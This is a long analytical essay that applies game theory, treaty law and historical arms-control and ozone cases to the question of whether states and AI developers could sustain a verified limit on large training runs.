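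Penalties or monitoring could do that. Suppose a cheating state has a 55% chance of being caught in time, after which both states race. Its expected payoff from cheating against a complying rival falls from 3.2 to about 2.0. Monitoring also helps the honest state, which can race too if it catches its rival cheating. With both effects included, the critical belief is about 0.26.

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating. At that level, a state whose rival complies does equally well by complying or cheating, so it would keep the agreement only if it were certain of its rival's restraint. States that doubt each other therefore need stronger monitoring.

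Whether Rubinstein's result applies also depends on the critical belief. In the version above, it is 4/(2 + 4), or two-thirds. A government that receives no confirmation thinks the chance that its message arrived is just under one-half, which is too low. If the critical belief were 0.44, that would be enough, and both governments could show restraint after a single message if fewer than one in five messages were lost. Reducing the loss from misplaced trust can therefore help as much as improving communication.

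### Which game AI development resembles

Two recent papers disagree about how often states would face an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel and colleagues, studies two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe, but there is no such risk if a paused state wins. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and the winner may take some or all of the benefits.

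The model produces four situations, which the paper calls worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it.

The cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely, largely decides which world the states are in. The paper doesn't calculate critical beliefs, but its equations imply the following values for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what winning requires:

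| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 9 | None, because pausing is better anyway |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the harm from loss of control reaches about 1.6. This threshold falls to about 0.8 if winning brings only 70% of the possible advantage, or if the outcome depends more on luck. A government that expected loss of control to kill its whole population would presumably put the harm far above both thresholds, though one that imagined a severe but recoverable accident might not.

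Agreement is harder when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The laggard then pauses alongside the leader only if the cost is at least about 3.6. When the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. Better information about the leader's restraint would not help, because the laggard races even when certain the leader has paused.

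These results depend on the generous assumptions that a pause removes all the risk, that both states put the same value on a catastrophe, and that they choose only once. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of researchers and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. They also accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, but argue that concern is growing. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so concern among the public and researchers doesn't necessarily lead to lasting government policy.

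Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes the opposite view, with qualifications. The working paper, dated December 2025, compares AI development with competition between firms that keep working long hours although all would prefer shorter ones. Dasdan argues that advancing is plausibly the better choice whatever others do. A developer that advances may capture the whole market if competitors hold back, and one that holds back may become irrelevant if they advance. AI development would then be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that everyone also prefers joint restraint to a race.

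A revision on 26 November 2026 corrected the paper's main theorem and made its conclusion about AI more conditional. Dasdan now says that the problem is one of assurance if nobody gains by breaking an agreement that everyone else keeps. Dasdan doesn't estimate the payoffs needed to tell whether that condition holds, and acknowledges a RAND model by Abraham and colleagues in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and an assurance game for others.

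Dasdan argues that even a likely winner would prefer joint restraint to a race, because a rushed system could destroy its builder along with everyone else. But the same danger makes advancing alone less attractive. A country that prefers joint restraint to a race would still be tempted to advance alone only if a lone developer were considerably safer than one in a race, perhaps because it has time to be careful. Gan assumes this in an example where the risk of catastrophe is twice as high when both countries advance as when one does. If most of the danger comes from the technology itself, advancing alone is nearly as dangerous as racing, and the assurance game is the better description.

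The current race among companies and governments doesn't settle the dispute, because mutual racing is stable in both games. Better evidence would be what a government did once it was sure its rivals had stopped, but no government has been in that position. A government's statement that it is willing to stop is weak evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would also want others to think it preferred restraint.

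Repeated play could make the difference less important. Dasdan derives a condition under which states in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever after a public alarm. Let G be the one-period gain from cheating, v the extra payoff each period from joint restraint rather than racing, ψ the chance of an alarm after a breach, and δ the value of the next period relative to the present one. Restraint can last if

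(1 − δ) × G ≤ δ × ψ × v.

With Gan's payoffs, G is 0.7 and v is 1.5. If each breach has only a 10% chance of raising an alarm, δ must be at least 0.82. But the threat cannot deter a breakout that settles the race for good. The condition also assumes that there are no false alarms and that every player sees the alarm.

### What people do with shared and common knowledge

The models treat common knowledge as a matter of logic, but experiments suggest that people respond to it in practice. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, a 2014 paper by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker, reports experiments in which participants imagined themselves as traders who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one. They received the larger profit only if the partner also chose to work together.

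The experimenters varied how participants learned that working together would pay more. With private knowledge, a participant knew the payoff but not whether the partner knew it. With shared knowledge, a messenger also told the participant something about what the partner had heard. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the payoff to both. Participants were most willing to risk working together with common knowledge, less willing with shared knowledge, and least willing with private knowledge.

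The payoffs were the same each time, so the difference came from what people thought their partners knew. This supports the idea that a public announcement can change behaviour even if everyone has already heard the news. But the partners faced a much easier problem than arms control, because both gained from working together and neither could profit by betraying the other. The experiment shows how people behave in an assurance game, but not whether AI development is one.

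In another experiment, in 2013, Giovanna Devetag, Hykel Hosni and Giacomo Sillari advised pairs of players to choose the action that would be best for both if both chose it. The advice helped even when each player knew only that they had received it themselves. In some conditions, players did better when each also knew that the other had received it than when the advice was common knowledge. To coordinate, people evidently don't need endless levels of knowledge about what others know. Governments may not either, although they would have far more to lose from a mistake.

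### Making compliance public

Lewis explained how people could reach common knowledge without working through endless levels of reasoning. They need a public event that everyone notices, that everyone can see the others notice, and that leads everyone to the same conclusion. Confidential intelligence usually doesn't meet the second condition. An AI agreement could provide public events of this kind in several ways.

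A public register could show whom the rule covers by listing the member states, the companies their laws bind, the large data centres under inspection and the approved training runs. Anyone could then see whether an important developer was missing. The register would give less assurance that the rule is kept, because a secret data centre would not be on it.

Joint inspection reports could provide that assurance. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* changes Rubinstein's game by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. With the payoffs used above, and if failures are independent, the players can coordinate as long as fewer than one in three of the mediator's messages fail. An inspection agency could act as the mediator by sending every member the same report at the same time. This would be better than having Washington brief Beijing and wait for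 a reply.

A single agreed finding is also safer than separate measurements. Lederman has argued that small differences in perception can prevent common knowledge even of something obvious. Suppose the American and Chinese estimates of a run's size can differ by 10%. If the American estimate is half the limit, China's might be slightly higher. China might in turn think that the American estimate was higher still, and enough steps of this kind lead to an estimate above the limit. Other philosophers dispute how often the argument works, but inspectors could avoid the problem by announcing together that the run was legal. This verdict could be public even if the measurements stayed confidential.

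Members could also declare simultaneously, for example by publishing their chip counts and halting large runs on the same day, so that nobody has to go first or wait for a last confirmation. It matters that everyone is present, since *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's problem persists when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

A model by Michael Chwe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shows why common knowledge matters. We can apply it to four AI developers, each of which will stop if at least three of the four do. If they sit in a square and talk only to their two neighbours, each knows of three willing developers, including itself. But none of them knows whether its neighbours also know of three, so nobody stops. If three of them all talk to one another, it is common knowledge among them that all three are willing, and they can stop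 together.

Public evidence can also destroy an agreement. Suppose two states each think there is an 80% chance that the other is complying, and each will keep complying only if it puts that chance at 44% or more. A public report of a secret data centre might cut one state's estimate to 30%. The accused state would see the same report and expect its rival to resume training, which would give it a reason to resume as well, even if the report was wrong. If only the rival had seen the evidence, it could have asked for an explanation before the accused state lost confidence.

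States have dealt with this problem before. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could privately discuss suspected breaches of their arms control treaties. Some disputes became public anyway. In the 1980s, the United States openly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, and the treaty survived the dispute. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and that dispute ended with the United States withdrawing from the treaty in 2019.

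An AI agreement could therefore require a private inquiry, followed by a joint public finding by a fixed deadline. The finding should specify whether the problem was an accounting error or a forbidden run, and what the state has done to correct it. The inquiry would have to be much shorter than the response window, or a cheat could use the time to finish a breakout.

### Whether common knowledge could replace enforcement

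Some people who want to prevent uncontrollable AI hope that common knowledge of the danger could achieve most of what a treaty would. They point out that drivers stop at red lights mainly because they trust one another to stop, not because they fear a fine. If every leading developer knew that building such a system would destroy its builder, and knew that the others knew it, none would have a reason to race. On this view, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is dangerous because it may be self-fulfilling.

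The point about inevitability holds only in an assurance game, where expecting others to race is enough to cause a race, and not in a prisoner's dilemma, where that expectation makes no difference. Persuading developers of the danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But they would still need to know that others were complying, and agreeing about the danger wouldn't help them detect a hidden training run. The traffic comparison is misleading here because drivers can see another car run a red light.

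The proposal also needs a level of agreement that doesn't exist. Researchers give very different estimates of the risk, and a developer that knows its rivals think the risk is low has reason to expect them to continue. Supporters cite mutually assured destruction as a precedent, since the common knowledge that both sides would lose a nuclear war has helped prevent one. But that knowledge depends on weapons each side knows the other has, and it did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands more.

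A single capable developer that didn't believe in the danger might cause a limit on training runs to fail, whereas a traffic convention can survive a few drivers who ignore it. Supporters of the proposal accept this, and most would also track AI chips and perhaps restrict access to them.

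## How an agreement between two powers differs from one among many

The United States and China could limit training runs by themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons, or dozens of states could join a single treaty, as they did for chemical weapons and the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues propose a mix of the two, a coalition led by the United States and China. The number of parties affects how sure each must be that the others are complying, how easily they can identify a violator, how they can retaliate, and when the law releases them from the treaty.

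### Confidence in one partner or in twenty

With the critical belief of 0.44 from the earlier example, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its only rival is at least 44% likely to do so. Suppose instead that it has n partners, that each complies independently with probability q, and that a single violator spoils the outcome for everyone. The chance that all of them comply is q^n, so the state should hold back only if

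q ≥ 0.44^(1/n).

| Partners | Confidence needed in each | Chance that all comply if each is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 59% |
| 20 | 96% | 12% |

A government that is 90% sure of each partner can therefore accept seven of them, but not eight.

These assumptions are pessimistic, because states' decisions to comply are often linked, for example when the same inspectors watch all of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that inspections work well enough to make every state comply, and that each state has a 50% chance of complying if they don't. Each state is still 90% likely to comply, but the chance that all twenty do is about 80%, compared with 12% if they decided independently.

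Many parties would also be unable to do much harm. If only three of the twenty partners had enough chips to break the limit, 76% confidence in each of those three would be enough. The number of partners able to break the limit depends on where it is set. Many countries could acquire the thousand or so H100s needed for a training run that passes the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. If the agreement could survive one violator, perhaps because the others could cut off its chips in time, the confidence needed in each of twenty partners would fall from 96% to 91%.

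Monitoring many partners can also cost too much. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country pays 0.86 at the start of the pause for just enough monitoring to deter one rival, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to it than racing. If it had to watch two rivals separately at that price, it would pay 1.72 and would rather race. Three countries could solve this by sharing one inspectorate to watch all three, which would cost 2.58 in total, or 0.86 each. Two powers can rely on their own intelligence agencies, but a larger group has a strong reason to set up a common agency.

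### Finding out who broke the rule

When only two states could have broken a rule, a government that complied knows the other is responsible for any violation. In a larger group, it may learn that a state cheated without learning which one.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in a 1984 paper on cartels, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms try to keep a product's price high by restricting output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing more, or that customers bought less than usual.

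The firms can still keep each other honest in the following way.

1. They restrict output as long as the price stays above an agreed level.
2. If the price falls below that level, they all raise output for a fixed period, which destroys everyone's extra profits.
3. When the period ends, they restrict output again.

A firm that cheats earns more at first but makes a price war more likely. If the price war would last long enough, cheating doesn't pay, so no firm cheats. Price wars still happen, because falling demand also lowers prices. The firms know that nobody has cheated, but they have to start the price war anyway, since cheating would pay if they ignored low prices. Porter found signs of this pattern in an American railway cartel of the 1880s, whose high prices repeatedly gave way to price wars.

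A worldwide count of AI chips could put states in the same position. If manufacturers' records showed 300,000 more chips than members had declared, inspectors would know that chips were missing but not who had them. Suppose each of a government's partners has a 5% chance of cheating, and a collective warning like this appears 90% of the time if anyone cheats and 5% of the time if nobody does. With one partner, a warning means there is a 49% chance that the partner cheated. With twenty, there is a 97% chance that someone cheated but only about an 8% chance that any particular partner did, so the government can't tell whom to accuse.

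The Montreal Protocol is an agreement among many countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It required all of them to end production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which probably meant that somebody was making the gas again. Their measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia but didn't identify the country.

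Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in China had admitted using CFC-11. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They couldn't trace the rest, partly because few stations elsewhere were close enough to the possible sources. China tightened its enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

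Scientists therefore needed about six years from the first rise in emissions to link much of it to one country. That was soon enough to protect the ozone layer, but a state in Gan's example has only 12 months to respond to a breakout. AI inspectors would have some advantages, because a chip stays in a particular building and its maker can record who bought it, whereas gases from different countries mix in the atmosphere. The more an agreement relies on monitoring individual sites instead of worldwide totals, the less a large membership hinders attribution.

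Even when only two powers have an agreement, they can't always identify the violator. If chips disappear, China may be hiding them, or smugglers may have sold them to a buyer in a third country. Unless the two governments can rule out smuggling, the United States could blame China for something China didn't do.

### Retaliation that spreads

In the CFC-11 case, no other country resumed production in response, and doing so would have brought little benefit. A secret training run could threaten other states much more directly, and some might want to resume their own runs.

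If one of two powers breaks an agreement, the other can punish it by resuming training without hurting any other member. In a larger group, resuming also hurts the members that complied, because each now faces another state training above the limit, and some of them may resume too. This resembles the cartel in Green and Porter's model, where punishment hurts all firms, whether or not they cheated.

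Mistaken accusations also become more dangerous as membership grows, because the number of pairs of states that could have a dispute grows much faster than the number of members. Two states form one pair, six form 15, and 21 form 210. Suppose each pair has a 1% yearly chance of a dispute that makes one side resume training, and that this ends the whole agreement. The yearly chance of collapse would then be 1% for two states, 14% for six and 88% for 21. Even if the yearly risk per pair were only 0.1%, the agreement among 21 states would have a 19% chance of collapse each year.

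A large agreement therefore needs penalties that reach only the violator. Members could stop selling it chips, refuse to service its chip-making machines, or close their cloud services to its companies. Twenty states can do more damage this way than one can, especially if they include the countries that supply the chip industry. But penalties also hurt the states that impose them, so each would prefer to leave them to the others. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model face the same problem.

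Two powers avoid that difficulty because neither can leave punishment to someone else. Their most obvious threat is to restart the race, but this may be too dangerous to both for the threat to be believable, as in Gan's high-risk scenario. A two-power agreement would also benefit from milder penalties, such as suspending chip licences or trade concessions until the violator admitted inspectors.

### When the law releases the other parties

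International law also distinguishes between the two forms. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies when a party commits a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A large forbidden training run would almost certainly qualify. If the treaty has two parties, the other party may use the breach as a reason to end the treaty or suspend it. If it has more, the options are narrower:

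- The other parties may suspend or end the treaty if they all agree, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that suffers particular harm from the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend its own obligations if a breach by one "radically changes the position of every party" in carrying out the treaty.

Under most multilateral treaties, one state's breach doesn't free another to stop complying with everyone. If a country illegally taxes French wine, France may be able to withdraw trade benefits from that country while keeping its promises to the rest. A limit on training runs can't be suspended toward only one country, because if France trained an enormous model in response to a breach by China, it would also break its promise to Japan.

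The last option deals with such mutually dependent obligations. The Convention's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind, where each state disarms because the others do. Under this rule, Japan could suspend its limit after a major secret run in China without asking any other member. It would have a much weaker case if a small member slightly exceeded the threshold, since that would hardly change every party's position. The rule protects an honest state from having to hold back while others race, but one serious breach could also release every member at once.

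A state also cannot end a treaty over a breach that has not happened yet. In May 1992, Hungary ended a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube because Czechoslovakia was building its own works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia did not violate the treaty until it diverted the water in October 1992.

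If an AI treaty prohibited only the training run, a government that discovered a secret data centre with 100,000 H100s could be in Hungary's position, with no breach yet to respond to. Once the chips were running, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by making it a violation to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

Under Article 65, a state that invokes a breach must also give the others three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. That would take up a quarter of a 12-month response window. Negotiators can replace these default rules, because the treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60. They could, for example, let all members suspend the limit for 30 days while inspectors investigate, and require a vote to extend the suspension. The United States has never ratified the Vienna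 Convention, but the International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the convention's rules on breach largely reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

### How the INF Treaty ended

Every point so far, except the difficulty of identifying smugglers' customers, favours an agreement between two powers. The main weakness of such an agreement is that it doesn't bind third states. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had this weakness throughout its 32 years.

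In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. China never joined, and it built a large force of such missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. Washington and Moscow had already seen the problem in 2007, when they jointly called for other countries to discuss a worldwide ban, but no ban followed.

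The United States gave a different legal reason for leaving. It had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019, it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia immediately suspended its own. The treaty ended that August. Within three weeks, the United States tested a ground-launched missile the treaty would have prohibited, and its defence secretary said he wanted to place such missiles in Asia.

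Russia's violation and China's absence were separate problems. Russia could have repaired its breach by destroying the missiles under inspection. Even with perfect Russian compliance, the United States would still have lacked a type of weapon that China, as a non-party, was free to build.

It is hard to know which problem mattered more. America's NATO allies blamed Russia for the treaty's end. But the United States stayed in for more than four years after first accusing Russia of violating the treaty, and President Trump mentioned China as well as Russia when he announced that the United States would leave. The delay suggests that the violation alone didn't make withdrawal inevitable, although the change of president in 2017 may also explain the delay.

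A state capable of breaking a limit on training runs affects whether the limit holds even if it stays outside the treaty. Suppose the United States is 90% sure that China will comply, but thinks a capable third state has only a 10% chance of staying within the limit if it doesn't join. The chance that both stay within the limit is then 9%. If joining raised the third state's chance to 90%, the combined chance would be 81%. Adding a party therefore lowers confidence that the limit will hold only if that party couldn't have undermined it from outside.

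A two-power agreement could still work for a while if other states were far behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor would need a couple of years to catch up, and the two governments could use that time to bring the other states into the agreement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit training runs.

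China and the United States at first presented their AI talks differently. After a May summit in Beijing, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, but the United States did not immediately issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations.

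Later that month, the leaders met in Washington, and both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and promised further talks on the technology's risks and benefits by November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News adds that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

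On these terms, neither government has to report a large training run, admit inspectors or stop anything. A later agreement could still use the channel for private inquiries like those in the Standing Consultative Commission.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a dialogue there in which the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would help each side understand the other's safety tests but wouldn't require either to test a particular model or act on a bad result.

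After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports only that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the military principle will work. The principle concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could follow it while training models of any size.

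The two governments remain far apart on limits. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Earlier that week, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead over China. Chinese officials who heard Bessent's remark would have little reason to expect American restraint. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

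Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, which works on international AI safety, published a paper by Chinese and Western scholars on how the two countries could check each other's commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that the other side can check. For instance, a promise to "train responsibly" is too vague to verify, but inspectors could test a claim that a data centre performed fewer than 10^24 FLOP in June.

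The paper discusses three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and draws on past cooperation between the countries. It describes some methods as more mature than others and calls for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. It proposes options for officials to consider, and neither government has committed to adopting them.

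Each government would also need to know whether the other was enforcing the limit on its own companies. Companies may break a limit that their government has accepted, as factories in China did when they used the gas CFC-11 after their government had accepted a ban on it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, but they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block verification before technical limits do.

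### Whether a few people could simply agree

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose, because so few people would have to agree. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) starts with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead four of the main American and British developers and have all warned that AI endangers humanity. Grace asks what would stop them if they talked and decided to pause together. In Grace's view, they are rich, clever and powerful, and could presumably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check compliance. China's leader would have to agree too, but Grace sees no obvious reason why they couldn't reach him or offer him something he wants.

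Small groups help. Grace names five people, four executives and China's leader. With a critical belief of 0.44, each would need 81% confidence in each of the other four, compared with 96% in a group of 21. Five people can also meet in one room and ask each other questions.

Part of the argument has since gained support. In September, the four executives took a single day to publicly agree on a slowdown. But their agreement didn't show any of them what the others were training, and it exposed their companies to an antitrust lawsuit.

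Cooperation can fail even between just two rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, even when there are only two and they know each other well. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that China has every reason to break an agreement if it believes American developers are secretly advancing, and that the United States faces the same problem in reverse. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about a pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya et al.).

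Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, nevertheless thinks that two governments could make an agreement without trusting each other. They would decide in advance which warning signs should trigger a slowdown, such as a rapid rise in the AI research that AI does on its own, or an unusual increase in compute use. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone built a dangerous system. Monitoring and penalties would have to make cheating not worth the risk.

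This could be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit because neither side would have to stop at once, but it might be harder to verify. Inspectors can estimate compute use partly from chips and power, but they would need access to a company's internal work to learn how much of its research was done by AI. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, and Wagman objects that Washington couldn't tell from this alone whether Beijing was complying.

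Grace's list also omits the American president, whose government would have to accept and enforce any binding limit. Even if the four executives and Xi wanted to stop, they would have to persuade Trump, who argued against regulation when he met Xi in November.

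## How many states must join for an agreement to last

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit, other states would have to decide whether to join, and every member would have to keep deciding whether to stay. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, first for companies that fix prices and then for countries that share an environmental problem.

### When a coalition is stable

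d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, gave the standard definition. In their model, some firms form a cartel and restrict output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A stable cartel meets both conditions.

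Outsiders get the high price without cutting output, so they always earn more than members. The cartel can still last, because a firm that leaves produces more, which lowers the price, and it may lose more from the lower price than it gains from the extra sales. In one of the paper's examples, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied the idea to treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

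An example with ten identical states shows why. Each state that shows restraint gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If n states show restraint, each of them gets n − 3.5 and each of the others gets n.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders |

If there are only three members, they do better to abandon the agreement, and everyone then gets 0. Four members each get 0.5. If one left, the other three would abandon the agreement, so the state that left would get 0. An outsider that joined the four would reduce its payoff from 4 to 1.5. An agreement among four is therefore stable. With five members, a state that leaves raises its payoff from 1.5 to 4, because the other four still have a reason to continue.

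Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, proves the general rule for this kind of model. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it brings each state. Changing the cost in the example gives these results:

| Cost of restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain for all ten states | Total gain if all ten joined |
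|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Hardly any states join when the burden of restraint is small compared with its benefit, even though the agreement could then achieve a great deal. When the burden is almost as large as the benefit, every state has to join and the agreement achieves very little. Kolstad calls this result "depressing", and also finds that uncertainty about the benefit tends to make the coalition smaller.

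The result depends on what a member expects to happen after it leaves. If the agreement ended as soon as anyone left, all ten states would stay, since each would get 6.5 by staying and 0 by leaving. But the other nine would still get 5.5 each by keeping the agreement, so they would struggle to convince anyone that they would end it.

Kolstad describes some later models that assume states look further ahead. In the example, this makes an agreement among eight stable as well. Its members get 4.5 each. If one left, the remaining seven would get 3.5 each, less than the 4 each could get as an outsider to an agreement among four, so more would leave until only four members remained. The first to leave would then get 4 instead of 4.5, so a state that foresees this stays in. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long,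 2021) also finds that agreements can be large, and can grow over time, if members cooperate only partly.

### When one outsider is enough

A limit on training runs fits this model poorly. In the example, restraint by four states out of ten provides four-tenths of the possible benefit. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, a single project outside the agreement could cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent. The members' restraint would then have only delayed the disaster. The delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but far less valuable than preventing the disaster.

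Suppose that only three of the ten states can train models above the limit. Each of the three loses 3.5 by staying within it. Each of the ten states gains 10 if all three stay within the limit, and nothing otherwise. Each of the three therefore nets 6.5 from the agreement and would get nothing if it left, so the agreement is stable. The agreement does not need the other seven states, which gain 10 whether or not they join.

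*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the same structure in climate policy. If warming past a certain temperature would be catastrophic, and both China and the United States must cut emissions to avoid it, each has a reason to cut when it is confident that enough others will. This is a coordination problem much like the assurance game. The AI game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma if one of the three states could get more than 6.5 by advancing alone.

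States without many chips can still weaken an agreement. MIRI points out that they could take in researchers who want to escape the rules, or host secret work for a member. Their companies could also undercut competitors that have to pay for safety and monitoring, giving those competitors a reason to lobby against the treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to cover every country eventually. They expect the United States and China to be able to bring in nearly all the others.

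### Experiments with a danger threshold

Fear of a shared disaster may keep the necessary states together without penalties. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know where catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is clearly worth the cost, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip bought paid every member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15, which came out of a separate €20 if necessary. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

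Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, or 15 each. A student who bought one chip fewer would save €1 but cause everyone to lose €15. Other groups knew only that the required number was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Each chip in that range reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, so students in these groups faced a prisoner's dilemma.

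Of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight avoided disaster. In each of the two failures, a single student contributed far less than promised. When groups knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided disaster. None of the twenty groups that didn't know the threshold avoided disaster. Sixteen of them had bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four had reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%. On average, groups that knew the threshold bought about 150 chips, and groups that didn't bought fewer than 80.

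In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then tested how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation by comparing five ranges for the tipping point, with 100 students in each. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment. If the range is w chips wide, buying the chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/w, so it is worthwhile only if w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

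| Chips needed | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
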